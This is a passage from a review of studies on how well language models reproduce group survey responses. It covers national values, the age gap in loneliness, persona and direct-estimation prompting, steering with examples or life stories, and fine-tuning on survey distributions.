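| Human standard | Each country's average answer | A matched respondent's own answer | Difference between two countries' published scores |
| Effect of Arabic | Score down by 0.016 to 0.033 | Score up by 0.015 to 0.033 in three models, down by 0.033 in one | Less of the real difference, similar total error |

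The first two studies found effects on their scores of about the same size, mostly in opposite directions, but the scores measure different things. In the religion example, a model that always answers "rather important" scores 1 when compared with the country's average but only 0.733 when compared with individual respondents, because most of them gave another answer.

The choice of questions could even reverse the measured effect of using Arabic. AlKhamissi and colleagues dropped every case in which the matched Egyptian and American gave the same answer. On a yes/no question, the two people in each remaining case gave opposite answers, so moving away from American answers raises the score for Egypt. Zahraei and Asgari kept questions on which people in both countries agree, where moving away from American answers also means moving away from Egyptian ones. Suppose Arabic raises a model's score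 from 0.47 to 0.50 on questions where the two countries differ but lowers it from 0.80 to 0.74 where they agree. If there are equal numbers of both kinds, a study that includes all the questions finds a loss of 0.015, while one that drops those where the countries agree finds a gain of 0.03.

LLaMA-2 did worse when asked in Arabic and AceGPT did better, which suggests that using Arabic helps only models with enough training in it. But *Multilingual != Multicultural (2025)* found that the link between a model's multilingual ability and its match with national values varied between model families, so greater language ability isn't a reliable remedy.

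The studies contradict any general rule that asking questions in the local language brings a model's answers closer to those of the people who speak it. For the Arab countries as a group, results from the larger and more recent set of models are weak evidence that it makes the match slightly worse. GPT-3.5's gain for Egypt could still be real. Running current models on both sets of questions, with and without the shared answers, would show how much of the disagreement between the studies comes from the scoring.

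### What a regional average can show

An average for the region can show whether a steering method brings a model closer to the region's combined answers, but not whether it brings the model closer to any particular country. Suppose 80 per cent of people agree with a statement in one country and 20 per cent in another of equal weight. The combined figure is 50 per cent, so a model that splits its answers evenly has a distance of 0 from the region but 0.3 from each country.

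If a model gives one distribution of answers for a whole region, its distance from the pooled answers is never greater than its average distance from the individual countries' answers, with the countries weighted as in the pool. Pooling can therefore make the model look more accurate, but not less. OpinionGPT's average error for the seven countries it groups as "Middle Easterners" is at least as large as its error for the group, and probably larger, because the countries disagree.

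The group also leaves out the Gulf monarchies and the Maghreb. Its low ranking therefore applies to a particular mix of seven countries and is weak evidence of how well the same model would match Saudis or Algerians.

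## Loneliness among older and younger Europeans

In France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, adults aged 18 to 34 report more loneliness than adults aged 65 and over, according to the *EU Loneliness Survey* (2026). The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, carried out the survey in late 2022. Respondents said how often they lacked companionship, felt left out and felt isolated. Each answer scores 1 for "hardly ever or never", 2 for "some of the time" and 3 for "often", so a person's total lies between 3 and 9.

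| Country | Average, 18–34 | Average, 65+ | Gap (older minus younger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5.05 | 4.06 | −1.00 |
| Italy | 5.09 | 4.19 | −0.89 |
| Poland | 5.38 | 4.27 | −1.10 |
| Sweden | 5.25 | 3.95 | −1.30 |

In *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026) tested whether three recent language models reproduce this gap between two clearly separate groups, people under 35 and people 65 or older. The earlier steering test on OpinionQA left out age, and OpinionGPT's "old people" include anyone born in or before 1980.

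Loneliness is a feeling that people report about their own lives, whereas most questions in the earlier studies concern opinions and values. A model could estimate older people's loneliness badly and still reproduce their views on taxes or religion accurately. But loneliness is a useful test because the survey result contradicts the common belief that older people are lonelier than younger people. A model that reproduces this stereotype will put the two groups in the wrong order.

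The direction of the human gap is well established, but its size is less certain. The main sample has 1,720 people in the two age groups, including only 98 older Poles. A second sample, which the survey team recruited from online consumer panels, shows a gap in the same direction in all four countries, but it is −0.52 in France and −1.35 in Italy. The pandemic may also have widened the gap. According to a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the share of people who often felt lonely more than doubled among those aged 18 to 25 between 2016 and spring 2020, but rose much less among people over 65. In 2024, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, still found young adults somewhat lonelier than older people.

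### Three ways of asking

The models were Mistral Small 4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Li and colleagues questioned each of them under three conditions:

- **Age stated.** The model answers the three questions as one adult living in, say, Italy in late 2022, and the prompt gives that adult's age group. This is persona prompting.
- **Age omitted.** The prompt is identical except that the sentence about age is missing. It still names a country, so this isn't a fully unsteered baseline.
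- **Direct estimation.** The model states what proportion of the age group has each total score from 3 to 9.

Stating age and direct estimation each need a version for younger and for older adults, which makes five prompts with the age-omitted one. Li and colleagues wrote the introduction to each prompt in three slightly different ways and scheduled 50 answers to every version:

$$3\ \text{models}\times4\ \text{countries}\times3\ \text{wordings}\times5\ \text{prompts}\times50=9{,}000$$

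Of these 9,000 draws, 8,911 gave a usable answer. All the prompts were in English. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

### How one model reversed the gap in Italy

| Italy | 18–34 | 65+ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 5.09 | 4.19 | −0.89 |
| Terra, age stated | 5.33 | 5.98 | +0.65 |
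| Terra, direct estimation | 4.95 | 4.10 | −0.85 |
| Mistral, age stated | 4.80 | 6.03 | +1.23 |
| Mistral, direct estimation | 4.74 | 4.78 | +0.05 |
| DeepSeek, age stated | 4.27 | 3.41 | −0.86 |
| DeepSeek, direct estimation | 4.44 | 4.13 | −0.31 |

When Terra played Italian respondents, its older personas were lonelier than its younger ones, whereas in the survey younger people were lonelier. Terra's average loneliness score was 1.79 points too high for older people but only 0.24 points too high for young adults. When the same model estimated the distribution of answers directly, both averages were within 0.15 points of the survey and the gap between the age groups was almost exactly right.

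An error of 1.79 points is very large for this scale. The survey's confidence intervals imply that a person's score typically differs from the group average by about 1.6 points. By that rough estimate, the score of one randomly chosen older Italian would typically have been slightly closer to the group's average than the result from Terra's 150 simulated ones. *Synthetic social data* (2025) reports a similar comparison for six models on WVS questions. A single real respondent was closer to the human average than the simulated data in 47.5 per cent of cases, and the average of two respondents was closer in 60.8 per cent.

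The pattern in Italy was common but not universal. Mistral's older personas were clearly lonelier than its younger ones in France, Italy and Poland under all three wordings, but its average gap in Sweden was close to zero. Terra's older personas were also lonelier in Italy and Poland under all three wordings. In France and Sweden its younger personas were lonelier, as in the survey, but the gap was much too small. Both models overstated older people's loneliness by 0.6 to 2.0 points in every country, while their averages for young adults were within about half a point of the survey. DeepSeek's younger personas were lonelier in every country, as in the survey.

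Small changes in wording could matter more than age. In Sweden, Terra's gap was −1.70 when it was prompted to answer the survey "as one adult" and +0.90 when it was prompted to "take the perspective of one adult". The difference of 2.6 points is twice the size of the real gap. Li and colleagues planned enough draws to keep the typical chance error in an average gap to 0.15 points or less, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Terra's average gap in Sweden across the three wordings was −0.47, which is close to the gap under the third wording (−0.62) but far from the other two. In a small extra check in France, reversing the order of the answer options changed Terra's gap from +0.50 to −1.67, but this is weak evidence because there were only six draws per version.

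For Mistral and Terra, direct estimation came closer to the real gap than persona prompting did in all four countries. Besides the change in perspective, persona prompting asks for three answers from one person while direct estimation asks for seven proportions, and the experiment can't show which difference matters. Terra may also have seen the results, since Berlingieri, Colagrossi and Mauri (2023) had already reported from this survey that loneliness becomes less common with age. Terra's accuracy in Italy depends partly on the choice of sample. Its error in the gap was 0.04 against the main sample but 0.50 against the consumer panels.

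### Whether stating an age helps

To measure how close a model came to the two groups, Li and colleagues averaged the sizes of its two errors:

$$L=\frac{|e_y|+|e_o|}{2}$$

Here $e_y$ is the model's average for younger adults minus the survey's, and $e_o$ is the same for older adults. When the prompt omits age, the model gives one average for the whole country, so $L$ can't fall below half the gap between the two groups' survey averages. Any answer between those averages reaches this minimum. In Italy, an answer of 4.6 would be about 0.5 too low for younger adults and 0.4 too high for older ones.

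The table gives $L$ with age omitted and then with age stated.

| Country | Minimum with age omitted | Mistral | DeepSeek | Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.50 | 0.50 → 1.00 | 0.89 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.75 |
| Italy | 0.45 | 0.45 → 1.06 | 0.97 → 0.80 | 1.01 → 1.02 |
| Poland | 0.55 | 0.55 → 1.24 | 1.22 → 0.77 | 0.55 → 0.98 |
| Sweden | 0.65 | 0.65 → 0.67 | 1.05 → 0.87 | 0.65 → 0.41 |

Stating age made Mistral less accurate in all four countries. Its error rose by only 0.02 in Sweden but roughly doubled in the other three. Without age, Mistral had done as well as any single answer could. It needed age to improve on that, but its answers moved in the wrong direction when age was stated.

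DeepSeek improved in every country, but Terra only in Sweden. Even so, in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and country, the answers with age stated were further from the survey than a single well-chosen number for both age groups would have been. Direct estimation did better than such a number in 11 of the 12 combinations.

### Errors that cancel

DeepSeek got the gap nearly right in France and Italy while getting both groups wrong. In France, its personas averaged 4.34 for young adults, which is 0.71 too low, and 3.40 for older adults, which is 0.66 too low. The error in the gap is the difference between these two errors:

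$$E=e_o-e_y=-0.66-(-0.71)=0.05$$

The unrounded figure is 0.06. A researcher who looked only at the gap would think the simulation was almost perfect, even though its averages were wrong by more than two-thirds of a point. In France, the errors in DeepSeek's gap under the three wordings were 0.55, −0.20 and −0.17, so they also largely cancelled out in the average.

A model can also miss the gap between groups even when its averages look acceptable. Mistral's direct estimates for Italy were 0.35 too low for young adults and 0.59 too high for older ones. Neither error is huge, but because they are in opposite directions, they add up to 0.94 and erase the difference between the groups.

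The better method can depend on which measure a researcher uses. For DeepSeek, persona prompting gave the more accurate gap between the age groups in all four countries, and direct estimation gave the more accurate averages. The gap shows which age group is lonelier, and the averages show how much loneliness there is. A model has to get both measures right to represent both groups.

Errors that are the same for every group are also easier to correct. Adding 0.69 points to DeepSeek's French averages would make them almost match the survey. The same correction would bring its Italian averages to 4.96 and 4.10, compared with real averages of 5.09 and 4.19. Shifting both averages by the same amount could not correct Terra's Italian personas, because the gap between the two groups would still be reversed.

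*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) found errors more like DeepSeek's on other questions. Doudkin simulated thirty American groups, defined by gender, age, region and education, and asked about life events such as marriage or a visit to an emergency room. When two models gave a probability for each event, their answers captured much of how the groups differed but were often too high or too low overall. Giving every group the national figure was still more accurate, with an average error of 4.85 percentage points against 6.08 and 5.09 for the models. Corrections based on a few groups with known answers reduced both models' errors to below the error from using national figures. Doudkin, who has a commercial interest in simulated panels, chose groups that differed widely and devised this analysis after seeing earlier results,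 so the analysis probably overstates how well the models order groups in general.

Li and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any set of 50 draws with fewer than 45 usable answers as unreliable. Four sets fell short, with 41 to 44 usable answers, and all four came from DeepSeek's older personas under the second wording. The researchers kept the averages but gave no confidence intervals for results that depend on them, so DeepSeek's persona gap has no confidence interval in any country.

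Several of the unusable answers contained low scores in the wrong format, so leaving them out may have raised the averages, though probably not by much. In Italy, DeepSeek's average for older people would have fallen by less than 0.1 points even if all nine missing answers had been the lowest possible score. Leaving out high scores could have changed the averages more.

### Stereotypes and other explanations

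Li and colleagues point out that Mistral's and Terra's errors fit a stereotype of lonely old age, but they don't claim that the stereotype caused the errors. They measured the errors without varying anything that would distinguish a stereotype from other causes.

The models may instead have answered as someone much older than the typical person over 65. Earlier German research found high loneliness among both young adults and the very oldest people. A model that answered as a 90-year-old when prompted with "65 or older" could therefore overstate the group's loneliness, even if its answers were accurate for 90-year-olds. Li and colleagues propose changing how the prompt describes age while keeping the model the same, which would help test this explanation.

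The models may also have favoured the middle answer for older personas. Someone who answers "some of the time" to all three questions scores 6. In the five cases where Mistral or Terra clearly reversed the gap, the average score for older personas was between 5.98 and 6.27. But many different sets of answers average 6, and the researchers didn't report how much the answers varied.

A lack of information could explain Mistral's errors better than Terra's. Mistral's direct estimates for the two age groups were within 0.14 points of each other in every country, as if the model had no information about the difference between them. Terra's direct estimates put the groups in the right order in all four countries, so a complete lack of information about loneliness and age can't alone explain its reversed gaps in Italy and Poland.

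### Averages and full distributions

As in the earlier religion example, a model can get the average right but the spread of answers wrong. Li and colleagues planned to examine the spread of scores but reported only averages and gaps.

Even a correct gap between averages can exaggerate how much age matters. For two groups of equal size, the share of the variation in scores that age accounts for is

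$$\eta^2=\frac{\Delta^2/4}{\Delta^2/4+\sigma^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores within each group. With a gap of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.6, roughly the human figures, age accounts for 7 per cent of the variation. If simulated people had the same gap but a standard deviation of only 0.5, age would account for 45 per cent. The averages would be right, but the two groups would overlap much less than they really do. If scores followed a bell curve, the average older person would be less lonely than about 96 per cent of younger people, compared with about 71 per cent at the human spread.

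Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found this kind of exaggeration in four models. They gave each model profiles of real respondents, including their ages, and measured how much of the variation in answers each trait explained. Political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent in the simulated answers. The pattern held for most combinations of question and trait they tested, though their main examples concern politics and country rather than age.

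### Age and values in older models

*The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of age for opinions and values. It compares the answers of six models, including the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, to 249 WVS questions with those of six age groups, from 18–24 to 65 and over.

Liu and colleagues sorted the questions into 13 categories, such as religious values and trust. Within each category, they reduced the average answers of every age group in 62 countries to three coordinates, placed the model in the same space and ranked the age groups by their distance from the model. If the youngest group is closest and each successive group is further away, the ranks run from 1 to 6 and the trend line through them has a slope of 1.

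In the United States, the models' values were generally closer to those of younger people, with exceptions such as happiness and well-being. This pattern was less evident in Ethiopia and Nigeria, and it varied considerably across models. Security and ethical values were the only categories in which all six models had a significant trend with age, in either direction.

Ranking the distances discards the size of the differences between them. Distances of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03, 1.04 and 1.05 produce the same slope as distances of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also be far from every age group and still count as leaning young. Their method therefore shows which age group a model is closest to, but not how badly it represents older people.

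They then told ChatGPT to suppose that it came from the United States and belonged to a particular age group. In eight of the 13 categories, its answers came no closer to the group's. Stating age did help with some questions, such as how often people get news from the radio, where ChatGPT gave higher frequencies for older groups, as in the survey. But the added sentence named both a country and an age, so the test, unlike the loneliness study, can't separate their effects. The test also covered only one model in one country.

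### Age and opinions in newer models

More recent evidence doesn't support a general lean towards the young. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They compared each model's most frequent answer with the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries. The questions covered personal values and subjects such as trust, climate change and gender equality.

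On average, the models matched the youngest and oldest generations worst. But this pattern came from combining models that behaved differently, and which age group a model matched best depended mainly on the model. The average gap between generations was also modest, at less than 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap of 0.051 was between religious groups and was the widest for any social trait.

Comparing a model's single answer to each question with individual people's answers has the same weakness as in earlier studies, because the score depends partly on how extreme a group's answers are. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large often chose the middle of the scale, which favours groups with moderate views. Wightman and colleagues found that this didn't explain their main results but could explain some of the differences between groups.

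Their prompts named no group, so their study covers default answers and can't show whether stating an age would help. The OpinionQA test by Hong and colleagues stated ages but didn't compare the results with answers to prompts that named no group. Outside opinion research, stating age sometimes helps. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that, in an emotion-labelling task, stating age raised a Mistral model's agreement with people from 0.483 to 0.611 and a Qwen model's from 0.603 to 0.641.

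## Steering with examples, life stories and past answers

A label such as "aged 65 or older" gives a model no information about the group's opinions, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. A richer prompt can supply some of that information by including the group's answers to other questions, a life story, or one person's values and past answers. If labels fail because the model lacks information about a group, richer prompts should help most with the groups whose opinions the model reproduces worst from a label alone.

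### A group's own answers as examples

In few-shot steering, the prompt includes a few worked examples. Meister and colleagues gave five models a country's name and the percentages of its people who chose each answer to five related questions, then asked about a new question. To choose the examples, they found the ten questions most similar in wording to the new one and kept the five with the most distinct answer distributions, so that a model couldn't just copy them. For comparison, they used prompts that only named the country.

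The table gives total variation distances on 100 GlobalOpinionQA questions that divide countries sharply. An even spread of answers scored 0.486. "Stated" means the model gave percentages, and "sampled" means it wrote thirty answers in a row.

| Model (2023–24 versions) | Stated, country only | Stated, with examples | Sampled, country only | Sampled, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 0.275 | 0.208 | 0.338 | 0.265 |
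| GPT-4 | 0.319 | 0.237 | 0.378 | 0.341 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.327 | 0.234 | 0.377 | 0.312 |
| Haiku | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.374 | 0.327 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.397 | 0.314 | 0.432 | 0.366 |

Examples cut the distance by 21 to 28 per cent when models stated percentages and by 10 to 22 per cent when they sampled answers. Asking for percentages instead of sampled answers often helped nearly as much as giving examples, and it requires no survey data. GPT-4's distance was lower when it stated percentages without examples (0.319) than when it sampled answers with them (0.341).

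Examples also made some answers less stereotyped. Meister and colleagues asked people how likely they were to read each of 235 books. Without examples, models answering as Democrats chose "very likely" 25 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for real Democrats. Examples considerably reduced this gap.

However, the researchers published no scores for individual countries, and their American groups covered only party, gender and race. Their results show that examples help on average, but don't show whether they help most with the countries or age groups that labels represent worst.

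### Stated percentages and sampled answers

A model can have the right information and still give the wrong distribution. Meister and colleagues told GPT-4 the probability that a biased coin would land on heads, then asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to "H" and "T" were often far from the figure in the prompt. It came much closer when it stated the probability or wrote out thirty flips.

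The same problem affected the survey questions. Averaged over all question sets and both kinds of steering, GPT-4's distance was 0.229 when it stated percentages and 0.550 when the researchers used its token probabilities. The second figure is worse than the 0.363 from spreading answers evenly across the options. A large distance in a study that uses token probabilities is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about a group.

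Part of the gap between stated and sampled answers is due to chance. Thirty random draws from the true distribution would themselves have an average distance of 0.115. If the model's errors and the sampling noise are independent and roughly bell-shaped, they combine as

$$d_{\text{sampled}}\approx\sqrt{d_{\text{stated}}^2+0.115^2}$$

For Opus, which had a stated distance of 0.226, the formula gives 0.25. Its actual sampled distance was 0.325, so chance explains only a small part of its gap. For GPT-3.5, the formula gives 0.313 and the actual sampled distance was 0.318, so chance could explain nearly all of its gap. In the loneliness study, too, direct estimation usually produced averages closer to the survey's than persona prompting did.

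Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to estimate the percentages for American groups. GPT-4 did better when it stated percentages, with a distance of 0.204 against the workers' 0.250. Workers were not significantly better at estimating the answers of groups they belonged to. The researchers don't find the models' lead reassuring, because people are known to misjudge what others think and nobody would base a survey's results on such guesses.

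### Generated life stories

A life story can make a persona more detailed without using any of the group's survey answers. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) generated about 10,000 stories by asking an OpenAI base model open questions such as "Tell me about yourself." Many stories didn't mention the narrator's age or income, so the researchers had a model answer demographic questions repeatedly as each narrator. This gave every story a probability for each trait.

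They then matched stories to real respondents in Pew's surveys. The score for a respondent *h* and a story *v* was

$$w(h,v)=\prod_l P_v(t_{h,l})$$

where $t_{h,l}$ is the respondent's *l*-th trait and $P_v$ is the probability that the story's narrator has it. If a story's narrator has an 80 per cent chance of being over 65 and a 50 per cent chance of being a woman, the score for a woman over 65 is 0.4. The researchers gave each respondent the story with the highest score, added the respondent's actual traits to it, and asked six to eight survey questions in a row. The model could see its earlier answers, unlike in most of the studies described so far.

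The paper's headline improvement of up to 18 per cent in matching people's answers compares carefully matched stories with randomly matched ones. The Wasserstein distance was 0.227 with careful matching and 0.270 with random matching, a reduction of 16 per cent. Compared with the better of two prompts that simply listed a respondent's traits, carefully matched stories reduced Llama-3-70B's distance by only 3 to 10 per cent in the three surveys. With Mixtral-8x22B, carefully matched stories did worse than a list of traits in two of the three surveys.

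Moon and colleagues broke down the results by group for one survey, on biomedical and food issues, using Llama-3-70B:

| Group | Better list of traits | Life story | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–49 | 0.229 | 0.200 | 13% |
| Aged 50–64 | 0.258 | 0.242 | 6% |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.318 | 0.303 | 5% |
| White | 0.250 | 0.233 | 7% |
| Other racial groups | 0.323 | 0.311 | 4% |
| Some college or more | 0.238 | 0.212 | 11% |
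| High school or less | 0.258 | 0.248 | 4% |
| Men | 0.243 | 0.213 | 12% |
| Women | 0.280 | 0.263 | 6% |

Life stories helped every group, but in each category they helped least with the group that the list of traits represented worst. For example, the gap between people over 65 and those under 50 grew from 0.089 to 0.103. These differences are small and come from a few questions, so they may not hold elsewhere.

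A plausible reason is that a story written by a model can't add information that models lack. It may draw out associations that a bare label doesn't, but if the model has learned little about older people, its stories about them will probably be less informative. The method also depends on base models. The distance was 0.413 with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-70B, compared with 0.227 for the base version.

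### Personas built from people's values

Abels and colleagues built personas from real survey answers. They took each respondent's answers to ten World Values Survey questions that underlie the map of national cultures described earlier, and turned each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". A model then answered 35 other questions as that person, and the researchers averaged the results over many people from the same country.

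A sentence saying that a person opposed homosexuality could lead a model to assume that the person was conservative about everything. Having the sentences written to discourage such assumptions reduced the error. The sentences also worked better than listing the person's survey answers.

The table shows the average error across 12 models for seven of the ten countries and territories, and for all ten together. The error is the difference between the model's average answer and the country's, as a share of the scale.

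| Country | No country named | Country named | Demographic traits | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Iceland | 0.125 | 0.157 | 0.114 | 0.097 |
| Japan | 0.152 | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.112 |
| Colombia | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.139 | 0.108 |
| Moldova | 0.191 | 0.165 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Ghana | 0.210 | 0.174 | 0.175 | 0.121 |
| Jordan | 0.213 | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
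| All ten | 0.164 | 0.154 | 0.138 | 0.108 |

Abels and colleagues report that the largest improvements were in underrepresented populations. Compared with prompts that named no country, prompts with values did reduce the error more for Ghana (by 0.089) and Jordan (0.088) than for the United Kingdom (0.038). The claim doesn't quite hold in comparison with prompts that named the country, where the largest reduction was for Iceland (0.060), mainly because naming Iceland had made the models less accurate.

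Prompting with values narrowed the absolute gaps in error between countries. The gap between Ghana and the United Kingdom fell from 0.057 when the prompt named the country to 0.035 when it gave values, and the gap between Jordan and the United Kingdom fell from 0.053 to 0.039. However, Jordan's error was about 45 per cent higher than the United Kingdom's under both prompts.

Compared with naming the country, giving the models demographic traits reduced the error for the United Kingdom from 0.117 to 0.100 but made almost no difference for Ghana or Jordan. Giving them values reduced the error for all three. The models may therefore be fairly accurate about which opinions tend to go with which values, but not about how common those values are among, say, older Ghanaians. The experiment didn't test this directly, and some of the gain from values may come from overlap between the questions. Religion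 is a major part of the cultural map, and four of the 35 test questions are about it.

Because the error compares only averages, a model could score perfectly while giving everyone the same answer. Even with value personas, the answers varied much less than real people's. Raising the temperature would spread them out but also pull the average towards the middle of the scale. The researchers corrected for this with

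$$P'(r)\propto P(r)^{1/T}e^{\beta r}$$

where $T$ spreads the answers and $\beta$ brings the average back to where it was. Suppose a model's answers to the earlier religion question split 20/65/10/5, with a mean of 2.0. Setting $T$ to 2 spreads them to about 25/45/18/12 but moves the mean to 2.18. A $\beta$ of about −0.21 then gives 31/46/15/8, with the original mean. The normalised Wasserstein distance from the human answers (40/30/20/10) falls from 0.133 to 0.06. To choose $T$, however, researchers need real people's answers to other questions.

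### Seven facts or 175 answers

Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, tested how much a person's other answers help a model predict a given answer. Their main data came from the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE), which follows people aged 50 and over. They simulated 5,461 respondents in France, Germany and Spain, once from seven facts, such as age, employment and education, and once from those facts plus the person's other answers, about 175 in all. In each test, they withheld only the answer the model had to predict.

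| Question | Seven facts | About 175 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Own health | 0.514 | 0.132 |
| Needing help to read medical instructions | 0.638 | 0.145 |
| Calculating compound interest | 0.581 | 0.374 |
| Willingness to take financial risks | 0.160 | 0.108 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.248 | 0.251 |
| Recent sadness or depression | 0.293 | 0.307 |
| Change in memory | 0.248 | 0.280 |
| Average of all 15 questions | 0.422 | 0.280 |

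These figures are total variation distances, and the average fell by about a third. The gains were largest for health, partly because SHARE has many health questions, so the prompt often contained answers closely related to the missing one. The extra answers did not help for life satisfaction, depression or memory.

On the compound interest question, nearly all the simulations based on seven facts gave the correct answer, while many real people got it wrong or said they didn't know. The model matched older people badly because it was better at arithmetic than they were, and a shortage of training data can't explain that kind of error.

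Giving the model the extra answers worked about as well as a conventional statistical method, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The random forest's average distance was about 0.29. It usually predicted individuals' answers better, but it had the advantage of being trained on other respondents' real answers to each target question.

Garzón and colleagues also tested whether simulated people reproduce links between answers. An American study of working adults aged 25 to 45 had found that financial knowledge, attention to the future and risk tolerance combine to predict retirement saving, with a three-way interaction of −0.19. To repeat this study, they simulated similar people from the US General Social Survey instead of SHARE respondents. Simulations based on seven facts showed no significant interaction. Those based on 465 survey answers on average showed one of −0.09,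 but reversed the direction of the link between risk tolerance and attention to the future.

All the main results come from Qwen3-14B, because SHARE's privacy rules don't allow researchers to send the data to cloud models. When asked about their chances of reaching a given age, both kinds of simulated people reproduced the decline with age but were too optimistic. The study is good evidence that past answers improve simulations of older Europeans, but because all the SHARE respondents were aged 50 or over, it can't show whether past answers reduce the gap between old and young.

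### How wording affects different groups

Researchers can also present the same facts in a prompt in different ways. Lutz and colleagues combined the three formats described earlier with three ways of indicating race and gender: a title and surname ("Ms. Hernandez"), a description ("a Hispanic woman") and a labelled list of traits.

On Pew questions, the interview format reduced the average distance of the best model, OLMo-2-7B, from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt used descriptions or lists, but the distance stayed at 0.14 with surnames. The interview format helped about as much for groups the model matched well as for groups it matched badly. With lists, switching from direct instructions to an interview lowered the distance from 0.17 to 0.14 for White men and from 0.13 to 0.11 for Hispanic women. White men, rather than a minority group, had the highest average distance of the eight groups.

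Wording had much larger effects when models described themselves in free text. After an English prompt to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8 per cent of OLMo-2-32B's self-descriptions were not in English, whereas all were in English when the prompt used an interview format. Surnames and the interview format also reduced the use of stereotyped words, such as "faith" for Middle Eastern personas.

The surname results show that less stereotyped descriptions don't necessarily mean more accurate opinions. For Middle Eastern personas, the descriptions are this study's only evidence.

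### Who has the data

A common objection to using real answers is that they make the prediction easier but aren't available for the groups that most need them. The methods differ greatly in how much they require:

| Method | Data needed from the group |
|---|---|
| Changing the wording or asking for percentages | None |
| Life stories | Traits such as age and education, but no opinions |
| Few-shot steering | Percentages for a few related questions |
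| Value personas | Individual people's answers to ten questions |
| Past answers, as in the SHARE study | About 175 answers from each person |

The study by Meister and colleagues partly supports the objection. To have a large enough pool of examples, they kept only countries with data on at least 600 other questions, which cut the number of countries from 138 to 19. Each prompt needed only five examples, so they could have set a lower threshold and kept more countries, but the examples might have been less relevant.

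However, a group can be scarce in a model's training text and still be well covered by surveys. SHARE interviewed almost 70,000 people for its 2021–2022 wave, mostly aged 50 or over. The Arab Opinion Index and the World Values Survey together cover much of the Middle East. Researchers often have the data these methods need for older people and Middle Easterners as broad groups. The objection is stronger for narrower groups, such as older people in one country.

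The available results also suggest that real data from poorly represented groups matter more than extra detail. Life stories, which add no opinions from the group, improved results less for older people than for younger ones. Giving models demographic traits did little to reduce the error for Ghana and Jordan, but giving them people's actual values clearly reduced it. These results come from different models, questions and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

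A small sample may be enough to build value personas. Abels and colleagues found that accuracy improved rapidly with the first few people from each country and then levelled off. But a researcher who can reach new respondents could simply ask them the question of interest. If *n* randomly chosen people answer it, the average error in their mean is roughly

$$0.8\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's answers as a share of the scale. With a standard deviation of 0.33, as in the religion example, six people would give an average error of 0.11, about the same as the value personas. Building personas from survey answers therefore makes most sense when the answers already exist and nobody can put the new question to the same population.

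## Training on survey data and what models know without saying

Researchers can train a model on survey answers instead of putting them in a prompt. OpinionGPT learned from text that members of each group wrote, without data on how many of them held a given view. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models directly on the percentage of each group that gave each survey answer.

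### Training on percentages

The SubPOP dataset has 3,229 training questions from 53 surveys of Pew's American panel, with the weighted answers of the 22 groups from the OpinionQA steering test. That makes about 70,000 group-question pairs. The test set has about 500 OpinionQA questions, which come from other Pew surveys, and 133 questions from the US General Social Survey (GSS), which a different organisation runs.

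Each training prompt gives the group as an answered survey question, such as region of residence with "South" filled in, and then asks a new question. The model computes a probability for each answer letter, and the training compares these probabilities with the group's real answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P_s\parallel P_m)=\sum_r P_s(r\mid q)\log\frac{P_s(r\mid q)}{P_m(r\mid q)}$$

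Here $P_s$ is the survey distribution and $P_m$ the model's. The divergence is 0 when the two are identical and becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose. In the earlier religion example, where people split 40/30/20/10, a model that splits its answers 20/50/20/10 has a divergence of 0.12. A model that puts 97 per cent on option 2 and 1 per cent on each of the others has a divergence of 1.95, so this kind of training works strongly against modal collapse.

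Each training step raises or lowers a letter's score in proportion to the difference between the share of people who chose it and the probability the model gives it. For the 20/50/20/10 model, it raises option 1's score, lowers option 2's by the same amount, and leaves the other two unchanged. Suh and colleagues made these changes with low-rank adaptation, as OpinionGPT did, but used one adapter for all the groups.

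The table gives average Wasserstein distances before and after training. "Prompt" means that the untrained model saw the same kind of prompt.

| Model | OpinionQA: prompt | OpinionQA: trained | GSS: prompt | GSS: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

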